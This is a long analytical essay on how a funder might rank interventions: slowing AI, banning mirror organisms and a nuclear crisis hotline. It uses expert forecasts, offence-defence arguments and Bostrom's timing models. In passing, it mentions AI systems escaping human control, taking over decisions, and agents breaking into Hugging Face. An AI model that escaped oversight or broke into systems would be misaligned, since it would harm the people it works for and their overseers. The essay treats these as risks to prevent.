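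There is much better evidence on the link between AI and biological risk, including the laboratory trial and experts' estimates of how much a specific advance in AI would raise that risk. There seem to be no published survey estimates of how much a comparable advance would raise the chance of nuclear war.

The nuclear link has weaker evidence behind it than the biological one, and it could be several times as important or much less important. If every disaster killed only the minimum number that counts (100,000 for an epidemic, 10 million for a nuclear catastrophe), the experts' rise in epidemic risk from 0.3% to 1.5% a year would mean 1,200 extra expected deaths a year. The experts' one percentage point for AI in nuclear command, spread over the 21 years to 2045, would mean about 4,800 a year, while the superforecasters' 0.07 points would mean about 330. These nuclear figures cover only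 the danger that limits on AI in nuclear command would remove, so a funder shouldn't count all of that danger as a benefit of slowing AI in general.

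## If AI changes another technology's risk, which one should be slowed?

If AI makes engineered pandemics more likely, a foundation that fears pandemics can try to slow AI, try to limit research on dangerous pathogens, or pay for defences such as screening DNA orders. The value of each choice depends on the others. In Righetti's model of small-scale bioterrorism, the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.15% without further help from AI and about 1% with it. If limits on pathogen research removed a tenth of the risk in either case, they would lower that yearly chance by 0.015 percentage points without the AI advance and by 0.1 points with it. Fast AI progress therefore makes those limits six or seven times as valuable. Likewise, slowing AI achieves less if the limits are already working.

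### The order of arrival

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom proposed differential technology development, which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. In biology, that meant advancing vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons. Bostrom doubted that a ban could prevent every violation, and with something like a self-replicating machine, a single violation could be fatal. But governments and funders can influence how fast each technology develops, and perhaps which comes first.

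Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues developed the idea into a full academic paper in 2022. They describe three kinds of technology that reduce the risk from another one, and Sandberg, one of the co-authors, gives examples of each:

- A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology itself. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with locks that require a code.
- A defensive technology protects people without changing the source of the danger. Airbags make a crash less deadly, but the car still drives the same way.
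- A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk. Solar panels generate electricity without the emissions of a coal plant.

The nuclear locks also show what can go wrong when protection comes late. The armed forces resented the locks, were slow to install them, and may even have set the codes to all zeros.

The order in which technologies arrive matters even if people eventually build them all. If a dangerous technology arrives in 2035 and brings a 0.5% chance of catastrophe every year until a complete defence arrives in 2045, the chance of a catastrophe in those ten years is about 5%. Delaying the technology by six years, or bringing the defence forward by six, would cut this to about 2%. Delaying both by six years would leave it at about 5%. This is a concern with slowing AI, because the people who develop vaccines and secure software increasingly use it too.

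Speeding up a defence also takes less agreement than a ban does. If ten laboratories each independently have a 90% chance of respecting a ban, the chance that all ten do is only 35%. If ten funders each independently have a 10% chance of paying for a vaccine, the chance that at least one does is 65%. This gives a foundation acting alone a strong reason to look at defences first.

*Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, names two conditions: people must be able to predict which technologies will raise or lower the risk, and to change when those technologies arrive. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible.

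### Counting the same reduction twice

When technologies interact, it is also easy to count the same benefit twice. The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% with certain advances in AI. They estimated that safeguards on AI models and mandatory DNA screening would bring it back down to about 0.4%. Advocates of slowing AI could claim to reduce the yearly risk by up to 1.2 percentage points, and advocates of safeguards could claim 1.1. Doing both can't reduce it by 2.3 points, because the whole risk is only 1.5%.

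| Measure | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing AI alone | 1.5% | 0.3% | 1.2 points |
| Safeguards and screening alone | 1.5% | 0.4% | 1.1 points |
| Slowing AI once the safeguards are in place | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1 points |

Whichever measure comes first gets almost all the credit, so a funder should value each measure given what else will be done.

The funder usually won't know what else will be done, so it has to use a probability. If q is the chance that the safeguards are in place and working, slowing AI saves (1 − q) × 1.2 + q × 0.1 points on average. That is 0.65 points if q is 50%, and 0.21 if q is 90%. At present q should be low, because the survey's safeguards included keeping frontier models proprietary, which isn't required now. Requiring it would also restrict how companies deploy AI, so part of the safeguards is a way of slowing AI.

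The three percentages aren't quite comparable, because the experts gave the 0.4% for a scenario in which the risk without safeguards was 1.25%, not 1.5%. In that scenario, the safeguards reduce the risk by 0.85 percentage points and slowing AI reduces it by up to 0.95. Adding the two reductions is still a mistake, because they total 1.8 points, which is more than the entire 1.25% risk.

A slowdown can also make safeguards more likely to be ready when the dangerous capability arrives. If it raised that chance from 30% to 60%, the expected yearly risk at that point would fall from 1.17% to 0.84%. The benefit would continue after the slowdown ended, for as long as the safeguards worked. A temporary slowdown is therefore worth much more if someone uses the time to put safeguards in place.

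These figures apply only to epidemics. DNA screening does nothing about a false missile warning or an AI system that escapes human control, so whatever slowing AI would achieve against those dangers has to be added separately.

### Is AI a risk or a risk factor?

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord distinguishes existential risks, which could destroy humanity's future directly, from risk factors, like great-power war, which make such disasters more likely. Ord guesses that about a tenth of this century's existential risk would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight one another. Since he puts the total risk at one in six, great-power war accounts for about 1.7 percentage points, or seventeen times his figure for nuclear war. The two figures overlap because a nuclear war between great powers contributes to both.

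Ord's table lists AI as a risk of its own, at 10%. By contrast, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that AI can magnify other existential risks even if nobody builds artificial general intelligence. The paper focuses on how AI affects the balance of power and the security of information. RAND's 2024 assessment took a similar view.

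AI can be both, so these views are compatible. People who think an AI system might take control have a real disagreement with those who don't, and evidence could in principle settle it. The rest of the dispute is about bookkeeping, which can change a ranking without any change in the facts. In this invented example, the total chance of a catastrophe is 9%:

- 2% for an AI system that escapes control
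- 2% for a pandemic that wouldn't have happened without AI
- 1% for any other engineered pandemic
- 1% for a nuclear war that wouldn't have happened without AI
- 3% for any other nuclear war

| | Classified by what kills people | Classified by what was necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2% | 5% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 4% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 3% |
| Sum | 9% | 12% |

AI ranks last in one column and first in the other. The second column adds up to 12% because it includes AI-assisted pandemics and wars twice, once under AI and once under the weapon.

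The second column is the right one for deciding what to slow. Each figure is the most that anyone could gain by removing that technology, so it is the upper limit on r. The figures can't be added together, because shared disasters are counted more than once. Moving those disasters into the AI row would leave 5% for AI, 3% for nuclear weapons and 1% for pathogens, which add up to 9%. But it would also make limits on pathogen research look a third as promising as they are, since such limits could prevent AI-assisted pandemics too.

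A risk factor can also be too broad for its size to guide funding. Public indifference to existential risk probably contributes to almost every item on Ord's list, so it could outrank all of them. A funder would still need a specific way to reduce that indifference and an estimate of how much risk that would remove.

### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Bostrom regarded an advance as neutral for security if it helps offence and defence equally. To apply this principle to AI, a funder has to know which side an advance will help more, and people have often been bad at predicting this. In the 1960s Soviet military censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish research on surfaces that don't reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers later used it to develop the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks such predictions are easier when the danger comes from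 a technology's defining feature, as in experiments meant to make a virus spread more easily. They are hardest for general-purpose technologies such as AI.

The same AI ability often helps both attackers and defenders. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) gives the example of a system that automatically probes a network for weaknesses, so that the network's owner can fix them or an intruder can use them to get in. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) measures the balance with a ratio, R, which is what one more unit of AI adds to the attacker's effectiveness divided by what it adds to the defender's. If one more unit raises an attack's chance of success by 2 percentage points when the attacker gets it and lowers that chance by 3 points when the defender does, R is about 0.67. Giving both sides one more unit then makes people safer. But if attackers adopt two units while defenders adopt one, the chance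 of a successful attack rises by 1 point.

R can also change during an arms race. In the model, the attacker's AI strengthens attacks and weakens the defender's AI. The second effect is zero until defenders start using AI, so a measurement taken before then would miss it.

The evidence on cyberattacks is mixed. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) considers how AI might change nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. For example, attackers need only one success, but defenders design the networks and can monitor them. Lohn concludes that there is no single answer. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), AI agents attacked and defended computers in live contests. Even when a defence counted only if the system kept running, defenders succeeded about as often as attackers got in, with no statistically significant difference. However, the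 contests lasted 15 minutes, too short for many multi-stage attacks, and real attackers can take months.

Those contests also had defenders who used AI from the start. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that a balance that favours defenders helps only organisations that invest in defence. For example, a hospital that runs old software does not benefit from a better tool if it never installs it.

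In biology, attackers probably have the advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a virus copies itself and spreads while scientists are still working on a cure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a RAND study that also found that biology currently favours offence, and that AI may increase this advantage. The same report finds little evidence on how well measures such as stockpiles and early detection would work against threats from AI. If these findings are right, a funder can be fairly confident that biological defences are needed but much less confident about which ones to buy.

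Funders can avoid some of this uncertainty by supporting rules on who gets access. *Asymmetry by Design* explores giving defenders access to AI's cyber abilities on better terms than attackers get, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos 5 to selected partners. For biology, Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND proposal for tiered access that would still let legitimate scientists use the data most open to misuse. Restricting public data could slow research, but probably by much less than slowing AI in general would. The protection is temporary, though, because other developers eventually build models with similar abilities.

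### Will defences have time?

Even if AI helped both sides equally with design, defenders might fall behind because much of their work is physical, such as building factories, distributing vaccines and installing equipment. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, software in critical infrastructure can go unpatched for years or decades, sometimes because the system can't be switched off or the developer has gone out of business.

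Suppose an attacker needs eight years of design work, while a defender needs four years of design and four years of construction. Without AI, both finish in eight years. If AI makes design four times as fast, the attacker finishes in two years and the defender in five, which leaves people unprotected for three years. Slower AI progress would shorten that gap, even though AI speeds up design equally for both sides.

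Bostrom made the opposite argument in 2002, that superintelligence would shorten the dangerous period between a new weapon and the defence against it. That is correct when designing the defence is what takes the time. If the attacker needs eight years of design and the defender sixteen, the same fourfold speed-up cuts the gap from eight years to two. So the faster AI progresses, the more a funder should favour defences that people can install quickly, or have already installed. (Attackers have physical work to do as well, as the novices in the laboratory trial found, so the gap may be smaller than in the first example.)

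### Defensive acceleration

Some people would rather speed up defences than slow AI. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls this defensive acceleration. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* sets out what its author considers the strongest case for it. Regulation may fail to eliminate AI cyberattacks, but security professionals with the best AI tools can find and fix weaknesses before attackers use them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks biology now favours attackers but that better technology could conceivably change this, and OpenAI has a biodefence programme with that aim.

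The approach suits a foundation well because it doesn't require rivals to agree and L is close to zero. Better vaccines and disease surveillance would also help against natural outbreaks, which may justify some of the cost even if AI never helps a terrorist. The field may also be neglected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes known spending on resilience as small compared with investment in AI. Britain's AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting society's systems, while OpenAI and its partners pledged $500 billion over four years for the Stargate data centres. The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical work on resilience, but it's unclear how much of that will go to defences.

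The main objection is that these defences do little about loss of control over AI. Similarly, Bostrom argued in 2002 that superintelligence might help protect people from dangerous nanotechnology, but developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safe.

Ordinary defences would still help somewhat. DNA screening could stop an AI system from ordering a virus just as it could stop a person, and better security might have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face. But an AI system that people have already put in charge of important work wouldn't need to break in, and one more capable than its makers might find methods that nobody had thought to defend against. Sandberg therefore looks to alignment, a safety technology for AI itself, which means making systems that don't pursue goals harmful to people. Vaccines and secure software won't make up for the lack of a reliable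 alignment method if very powerful AI arrives first.

Defensive acceleration therefore weakens the case for slowing AI less if more of the danger from AI comes from loss of control. In the invented example, AI was necessary for 5 percentage points of risk. Defences that stopped every AI-assisted pandemic and nuclear war would leave 2 of those points, all from loss of control. With those defences, a funder who thinks loss of control is very unlikely would have little reason to slow AI, but one who thinks it accounts for most of the danger would have nearly as much reason as before.

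## What does waiting cost?

The loss from delay, L in the expression for the value of slowing, differs enormously between technologies.

### What people would give up

A ban on mirror organisms probably gives up the least. Researchers mainly hoped to use the organisms to produce mirror-image drugs cheaply. These drugs last longer in the body because its enzymes don't easily break them down. Chemists can already make many such molecules without a living cell, though slowly and at greater expense. A ban that covers only the organisms would therefore make some future medicines more expensive or delay them.

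Gain-of-function research has produced more benefits, according to its defenders. The ferret experiments announced in 2011 identified mutations that help H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals, so teams that sequence viruses from birds and cattle can watch for them. Knowing which strains are closest to spreading among people also helps officials choose which vaccines to prepare. And adapting a coronavirus to infect mice lets researchers test vaccines and drugs in those mice. Critics reply that such predictions have rarely changed how anyone responded to an outbreak, and that scientists can learn much of this by studying weakened viruses or single viral proteins.

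Banning the riskiest flu experiments could cause about as many deaths as it prevents. Suppose, for illustration, that natural flu pandemics kill an average of 150,000 people a year, and that the experiments help to prevent 1% of those deaths, or 1,500 a year. If the experiments also carry a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 10 million people, they cause an average of 1,000 deaths a year, so a ban would result in 500 more deaths a year overall. If they prevent only 0.1% of pandemic deaths, or 150 a year, a ban would save 850 lives a year overall.

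For nuclear weapons, a crisis hotline sacrifices no deterrence, while deep cuts might make a conventional war between great powers more likely.

Delaying AI could delay new medicines, economic growth and help against other dangers, including pandemics. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would stop all those deaths as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would lead to as many expected deaths as an extra 0.75 percentage points of extinction risk, counting only people now alive. If it would prevent a tenth of them, a one-year delay that lowered extinction risk by more than 0.075 points would be worthwhile.

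Even a threshold of 0.075 points may be too high, because new drugs need trials and factories however quickly someone designs them, and a limit on the most capable general models needn't stop work on specialised medical AI.

### A rule for when to stop waiting

The losses from delay build up every year, while the safety gained each year tends to shrink as researchers solve the easier problems. At some point waiting stops being worthwhile. The simplest model of that point, which Bostrom credits to Binder, sets two kinds of risk against each other. The background hazard, h, is the yearly chance of a disaster that superintelligence would prevent. The transition risk, p(t), is the one-off chance that superintelligence itself causes a disaster if people launch it in year t. To survive, people have to get through the wait and then through the launch:

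S(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t))

Differentiating gives the effect of waiting slightly longer:

S′(t) = e^(−ht) × (−p′(t) − h(1 − p(t)))

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly fall in p is greater than h(1 − p). We multiply h by (1 − p) because a background disaster makes a difference only if the launch would have gone well.

Suppose p starts at 10% and falls at a continuous rate of 20% a year, which is about 18% over each year. The yearly fall is 0.2p, and the best time to launch is when p has dropped to h ÷ (h + 0.2).

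| Background hazard per year | Where the figure comes from | Launch when p falls to | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | Toby Ord's estimates for existential risks other than AI | 0.35% | 16.8 years |
| 0.2% | A more pessimistic view of the same risks | 1% | 11.6 years |
| 0.75% | Share of people who now die each year | 3.6% | 5.1 years |
| 2.5% | One divided by the 40 years the average person has left | 11.1% | None |

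Launching at once gives a 90% chance of survival. Waiting 11.6 years raises that to nearly 97% if the hazard during the wait is 0.2% a year, but lowers it to 74% if the hazard is 2.5% a year.

The first two rows are about the survival of humanity, and the last two about the survival of people now alive. The danger from AI and the rate at which it is becoming safer are the same in every row, yet the wait ranges from nothing to almost 17 years. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* similarly concludes that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce the total risk to humanity's survival if the risk from AI is high relative to the other risks combined.

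The rule sets a level of risk rather than a date, so people who apply it again after a year of progress get the same launch date as before. But rivals may apply it with different yearly chances of destruction. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would launch once the transition risk fell to 4.8%, while someone concerned with humanity as a whole, using 0.2%, would wait until it fell to 1%. If safety research then cut the risk from 6% to 4%, that government might launch at four times the risk that the rest of the world should accept.

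The model crudely assumes that a successful launch removes the background hazard completely. It also gives no value to the years before a disaster, so if safety research stopped making progress, the rule would favour an immediate launch even at a 99% risk, because a constant hazard eventually kills everyone.

### Bostrom's case for a short wait

Bostrom's paper develops this reasoning for people alive today, leaving out future generations and more exotic matters such as whether the world is a simulation. Bostrom rejects the common comparison of developing superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. He compares it instead to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, who might die from the operation but will die from the disease without it.

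The paper begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. The average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would bring medicine good enough to keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

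(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom has warned critics against reading the first figure as an acceptable level of risk. The figure is only the point at which life expectancy stops rising, and this version of the model leaves out important considerations, including who gains and whether people value their thousandth year as much as their fiftieth. The paper adds that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

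The next version allows people to wait while safety improves. If p₀ is the risk today, r the continuous rate at which it falls, m₀ the yearly chance of death before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the chance afterwards (1/1,400), the best time to launch is

t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if this is negative.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today | 95% risk today |
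|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years in the top right cell as well. A reader who recalculated the table found the error, and the formula confirms 31.4.)

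Long waits make sense only if the risk starts high and falls slowly. If it falls fast, a couple of years is enough. If it hardly falls at all, people die during the wait while the risk stays almost the same.

These results depend heavily on how much people care about the distant years of their own lives. With a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years of expected life is worth about 33 years today and 40 years is worth about 18, so success makes a person's expected life less than twice as valuable, rather than 35 times. The 97% limit falls to 44%. For a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years. It returns to zero if life after superintelligence would also be twice as good.

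The best launch date also differs from person to person. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years, and someone with ten years left about four months. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off therefore favours an earlier launch, since the old and the sick have less to lose and can't wait for better odds.

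The paper's practical advice comes from a two-stage version of its model. Before anyone has built artificial general intelligence, safety researchers can only study weaker systems. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with their research. In the paper's main scenarios, the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. A risk of 20% would drop to about 10.5% in the first 16 months, but only to about 8% in the five years that follow. If the technology already exists at the start, the best pause is about 16 months whether the risk starts at 20% or at 50%. Bostrom summarizes the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the capability quickly, then pause briefly before using it widely.

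That advice depends on the burst of progress at the start of the second stage, and those rates are assumed rather than measured. It also requires whoever has the system to stop when using it would be most profitable. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. For example, it could come so early that people won't support another one, or it could turn into a permanent ban.

Tests would help in deciding when to launch. In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and researchers test it each time they have cut the risk by a fifth. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In one scenario with the technology five years away, testing doubles the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%.

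### Objections to the paper, and Bostrom's replies

One weakness of the model is that it overstates deaths during a short delay roughly threefold. It gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which produces the right average remaining lifespan but puts far too many deaths in the near future. In the model, 22% of people now alive die within ten years. At the present death rate of about 0.75% a year, about 7% would, or slightly more as they age. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, putting 0.75% into Bostrom's formula lengthens the best wait from 8 months to about 11 years, or a little less if we allow for ageing. This correction undermines much of the case for hurrying without changing the paper's ethics.

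A small concern for future generations has a similar effect. In the comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader reran the same case assuming people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. The wait again grew from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the chance that the launch kills everyone fell from about 19% to 6%. Every wait in the table above grew by at least four years.

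The researcher Jan Kulveit objected that even people who care only about the living want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to do well, and they don't want the world to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting but concern for elderly parents favours haste, and that preferences about the end of the world belong in a separate analysis of existential risk. His point about children and parents is fair. But living people do care whether the world ends, and because the paper sets that preference aside, it measures something narrower than what is good for them by their own standards.

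Other readers thought it was wrong to build the analysis around existing people. Bostrom answered that this view is one part of a more plausible mixture, not necessarily correct by itself, and that earlier papers had taken the opposite view and counted all possible future people. Bostrom also thinks that governments in practice come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live.

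The statistician Olle Häggström is much less forgiving in *Full speed ahead!*, where he calls the restriction to existing people a kind of deniability clause, since it lets Bostrom disown any recommendation as merely the result of a calculation. He also complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, and thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. When Kulveit raised a similar point about the surgery comparison, Bostrom replied that the patient does make the final decision, and that someone can still work out the trade-offs to inform it. But no individual could refuse the launch of superintelligence the way a patient can refuse an operation.

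Another critic observed that the model treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, yet it is arguably better, because humanity would survive. Bostrom replied that killing people on purpose may be wrong in a way that allowing a technology to progress is not, and that the second option would also be extremely unequal. Both points may be right, but the model includes neither, so the comparison is a good reason not to base the decision on life expectancy alone.

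Several readers asked why the paper gives no probability that medicine will extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that such progress would justify a slower pace, but he considers the record so far poor. In the paper's scenario where the technology already exists, the best pause for a 50% risk would grow from 16 months to about six years if the yearly death rate fell to 0.07% before the launch. A funder could reduce the number of people who die during a slowdown by paying for research on ageing.

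### What economists find

Economists have mostly asked how much danger a society should accept for the sake of growth. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a planner who acts for humanity as a whole. They expect that AI able to do all economically valuable work could raise growth towards 20% to 30% a year, the pace at which computing power has historically increased. Against this they set the chance of doom, which they break into steps:

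doom = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that such AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over the main decisions, p₃ that its goals conflict with human flourishing, and p₄ that goals that start out good later go wrong and nobody can correct them. If each is 50%, the chance of doom is about 19%.

Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would give up a great deal to remove even a small risk of extinction, and might not develop such AI at all if some risk were unavoidable. In the paper's 2025 version, the planner reportedly accepts a one-off extinction risk only if it is below 0.28%, hundreds of times lower than Bostrom's 97%.

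The economist Charles Jones reached results between these extremes. Bostrom summarises a 2016 paper in which Jones treats safety as a luxury good. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives while an extra year of life keeps its value, so it can be best to restrain growth. In a 2024 paper, Jones models a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but brings a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best choice depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption declines, and the planner tolerates much more risk if AI also lowers mortality.

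A simplified calculation shows why that decline matters. Suppose consumption per person, c, starts at 1 and grows by 2% a year without AI and 20% with it. A year of life is worth either 6 − 1/c, which can never exceed 6, or 5 + ln(c), which has no upper limit. At today's consumption, both formulas value a year at 5, and a small increase in consumption adds the same amount to each. The table gives the largest one-off extinction risk that a planner should accept in return for the faster growth.

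| Value of a year of life | Future discounted at 1% a year | Future discounted at 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, 6 − 1/c | 4.8% | 0.7% |
| Unbounded, 5 + ln(c) | 72% | 88% |

With the bounded formula, ordinary growth eventually makes people nearly as well off as AI would, so AI only brings their prosperity forward, while extinction takes all of it away. Giving more weight to later generations therefore lowers the acceptable risk. With the unbounded formula, it raises the acceptable risk, because later generations keep gaining from ever greater wealth. Growiec and Prettner likewise find that only unbounded utility can overturn their result, and that even then the planner would pay a great deal for safety. The bounded formula seems more credible, because growth of 20% a year for five centuries would multiply consumption by more than 10^39, which no physical economy could supply.

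Most of the remaining gap comes from how the two models treat longer life. In Bostrom's model, everyone who dies during the wait loses centuries of life. Growiec and Prettner's planner counts consumption and the survival of humanity, not how long each person lives, so ordinary deaths don't count as a loss if the population replaces its dead. The planner also gives future generations more weight than Bostrom's model, which treats extinction as no worse than the deaths of the people now alive. A reader who accepts the equations in both papers still has to decide whose losses to count.

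### Why small benefits make restraint easier

Under the same models, restraint is much easier to justify for a technology that offers little. If drugs made by mirror organisms added a month to the average life, Bostrom's first calculation would put the limit on acceptable risk at 0.2%, compared with the 97% it gives for AI. If they added a day, the limit would be about one in 15,000. Anyone who thinks mirror organisms are more likely than that to kill everyone should want to do without them, even when counting only people now alive.

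The timing rule works the same way, because h includes only the dangers that a technology would remove. If the disasters a technology prevented had a yearly chance of one in a million, a transition risk that started at 10% and fell as before would justify waiting almost 50 years.

Pathogen research fits the rule less well because it has no single launch. Each year of experiments brings some knowledge and some chance of an accident, so a funder has to judge whether that year's benefit exceeds its risk. Jones's model of a yearly extinction risk fits better. Stopping one class of experiments can make sense even while similar work continues, and officials can reverse the decision if a safer method becomes available.

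Among people who agree about how dangerous AI is, those who expect less benefit from it have more reason to slow it. Someone who thinks superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths should use a hazard of about 0.075% instead of 0.75%, which raises the best wait in the earlier example from 5 years to 16. But sceptics and enthusiasts about AI's benefits often disagree about the danger too, because many people who doubt that AI could cure ageing also doubt that it could kill everyone.

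## Why do the methods disagree about putting AI first?

The methods are easier to compare when applied to the same three interventions. The first is a three-year delay of the most capable AI, binding on every leading developer. The second is a lasting worldwide ban on building mirror organisms, which would still let chemists make mirror-image molecules. The third is the crisis communications network from the 2024 nuclear survey, which would link the leaders of all nuclear-armed states.

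| Method | Order | What drives the result |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 | Superforecasters: network, slowdown, ban. Specialists: slowdown, network, ban | Size of each risk (nobody forecast mirror life separately, so the ban takes the figure for all engineered pathogens) |
| Forecasts of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: slowdown, network, ban. Specialists: slowdown, ban, network | Some people would probably survive a nuclear war |
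| RAND's qualitative assessment | No formal order, but it favours planning for nuclear war and more research on AI; mirror life not covered | Evidence about AI is the weakest |
| Marginal returns | Network first, the others unclear | Only the network has survey estimates of what money would achieve |
| Interaction effects | Slowdown first, the others unclear | AI raises biological and nuclear risk, unless safeguards work |
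| Timing models, for people now alive | Ban and network ahead of slowdown | Only delaying AI could cost many lives |

Each method measures only part of an intervention's value. A single ranking requires combining all the parts and guessing some of them.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Suppose the foundation gives its whole $100 million to one of three campaigns, with these effects by the middle of the century:

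- Slowdown: the money adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a slowdown, which would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2 points. AI would otherwise have prevented 1% of all deaths during the three years.
- Ban: the money adds 5 points to the chance of a lasting ban, which would lower the risk of a catastrophe by 0.1 points and sacrifice almost nothing.
- Network: the money lowers the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 0.025 points, a fifth of what the experts' medians imply for $500 million.

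The 2 points are half the gap between the AI panel's slow and rapid scenarios. The other figures for the slowdown and the ban are guesses. The superforecasters' medians imply that 18% of AI catastrophes and 2% of the larger nuclear ones would end in extinction. The 10% figure for mirror life is a guess. Catastrophes that don't end in extinction are assumed to kill a tenth of humanity, except for half of the nuclear ones, which are assumed to kill 10 million people.

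| Expected lives saved by $100 million | Slowdown | Ban | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 83,000 | 79,000 | 124,000 |
| The money adds 0.4 points to the chance of a slowdown | 167,000 | 79,000 | 124,000 |
| The slowdown has a one-in-four chance of raising the risk by 2 points instead | 40,000 | 79,000 | 124,000 |
| AI would have prevented 10% of deaths | 50,000 | 79,000 | 124,000 |
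| The ban lowers the risk by 0.2 points | 83,000 | 158,000 | 124,000 |
| Superforecasters' figures for the network | 83,000 | 79,000 | 12,000 |
| Superforecasters' figures for the network and for AI risk | 9,000 | 79,000 | 12,000 |

Every row except the first changes the order. The slowdown ranks above the network if the money raises the slowdown's chance of success by 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.2, and nobody can estimate that chance so precisely. If AI would have prevented more than about 23% of deaths, the slowdown would do net harm.

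The last two rows show the risk of mixing sources. A funder who uses the superforecasters' low estimates for nuclear war but the experts' higher ones for AI will rank the slowdown well above the network. In 2022, however, superforecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at about a seventh of the AI specialists' figure. Applying that ratio to the slowdown puts the network slightly ahead again. The ban then comes first, but only because nobody has given a sceptical estimate for mirror life.

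### How much worse is extinction?

These figures count only people now alive. Longtermists, who think that influencing the far future is a key moral priority, would add everyone who might live later. Their argument has four steps:

1. Extinction would prevent all future generations.
2. Those generations could contain far more people than are alive today.
3. It is a great loss if people who would have had good lives never exist.
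4. So even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction can be worth more than saving many lives now.

The philosopher Derek Parfit judged a war that kills everybody to be many times worse than one that kills 99% of people. David Thorstad, a critic of longtermism, starts from this comparison in *High risk, low reward*.

A little longtermism is enough to put the slowdown first among the three campaigns. It moves into first place once a funder counts extinction as the loss of about 9 billion future lives, roughly one more generation the size of the present population. On the starting assumptions, $100 million spent on the slowdown lowers the chance of extinction by about 7 in a million, compared with 5 in a million for the ban and 2.5 in a million for the network. But even if the funder counts trillions of future lives, the slowdown is at most about three times as valuable as the network, because the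 network also lowers the chance of extinction.

The main reply is to reject the third step. Many people don't think it is an overwhelming loss if someone never comes into existence. Shulman and Thornley also object that a democratic government that accepted the argument in full would have to impose extreme burdens on its citizens for minuscule reductions in existential risk, and would lose their support.

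### Is ordinary cost-benefit analysis enough?

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments don't need longtermism to justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes. The measures they propose for the United States pass a standard test even if it gives no weight to future generations, because about 80% of the years of American life they would save are those of people already alive.

Shulman and Thornley argue that following this test would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist policy would. The best measures against extinction, such as AI safety research and early detection of pathogens, also save present lives cheaply, so a government using the test would fund them anyway, and spending beyond that brings steeply diminishing returns. The one difference they think might be important is that a longtermist government would build refuges where a few survivors could outlast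 a disaster and rebuild civilisation. But they calculate that $5 a year from each American would pay for extensive refuges. With the same budget, a longtermist government would probably also move some money from nuclear risks to AI and pandemics, but they expect this to change existential risk only slightly.

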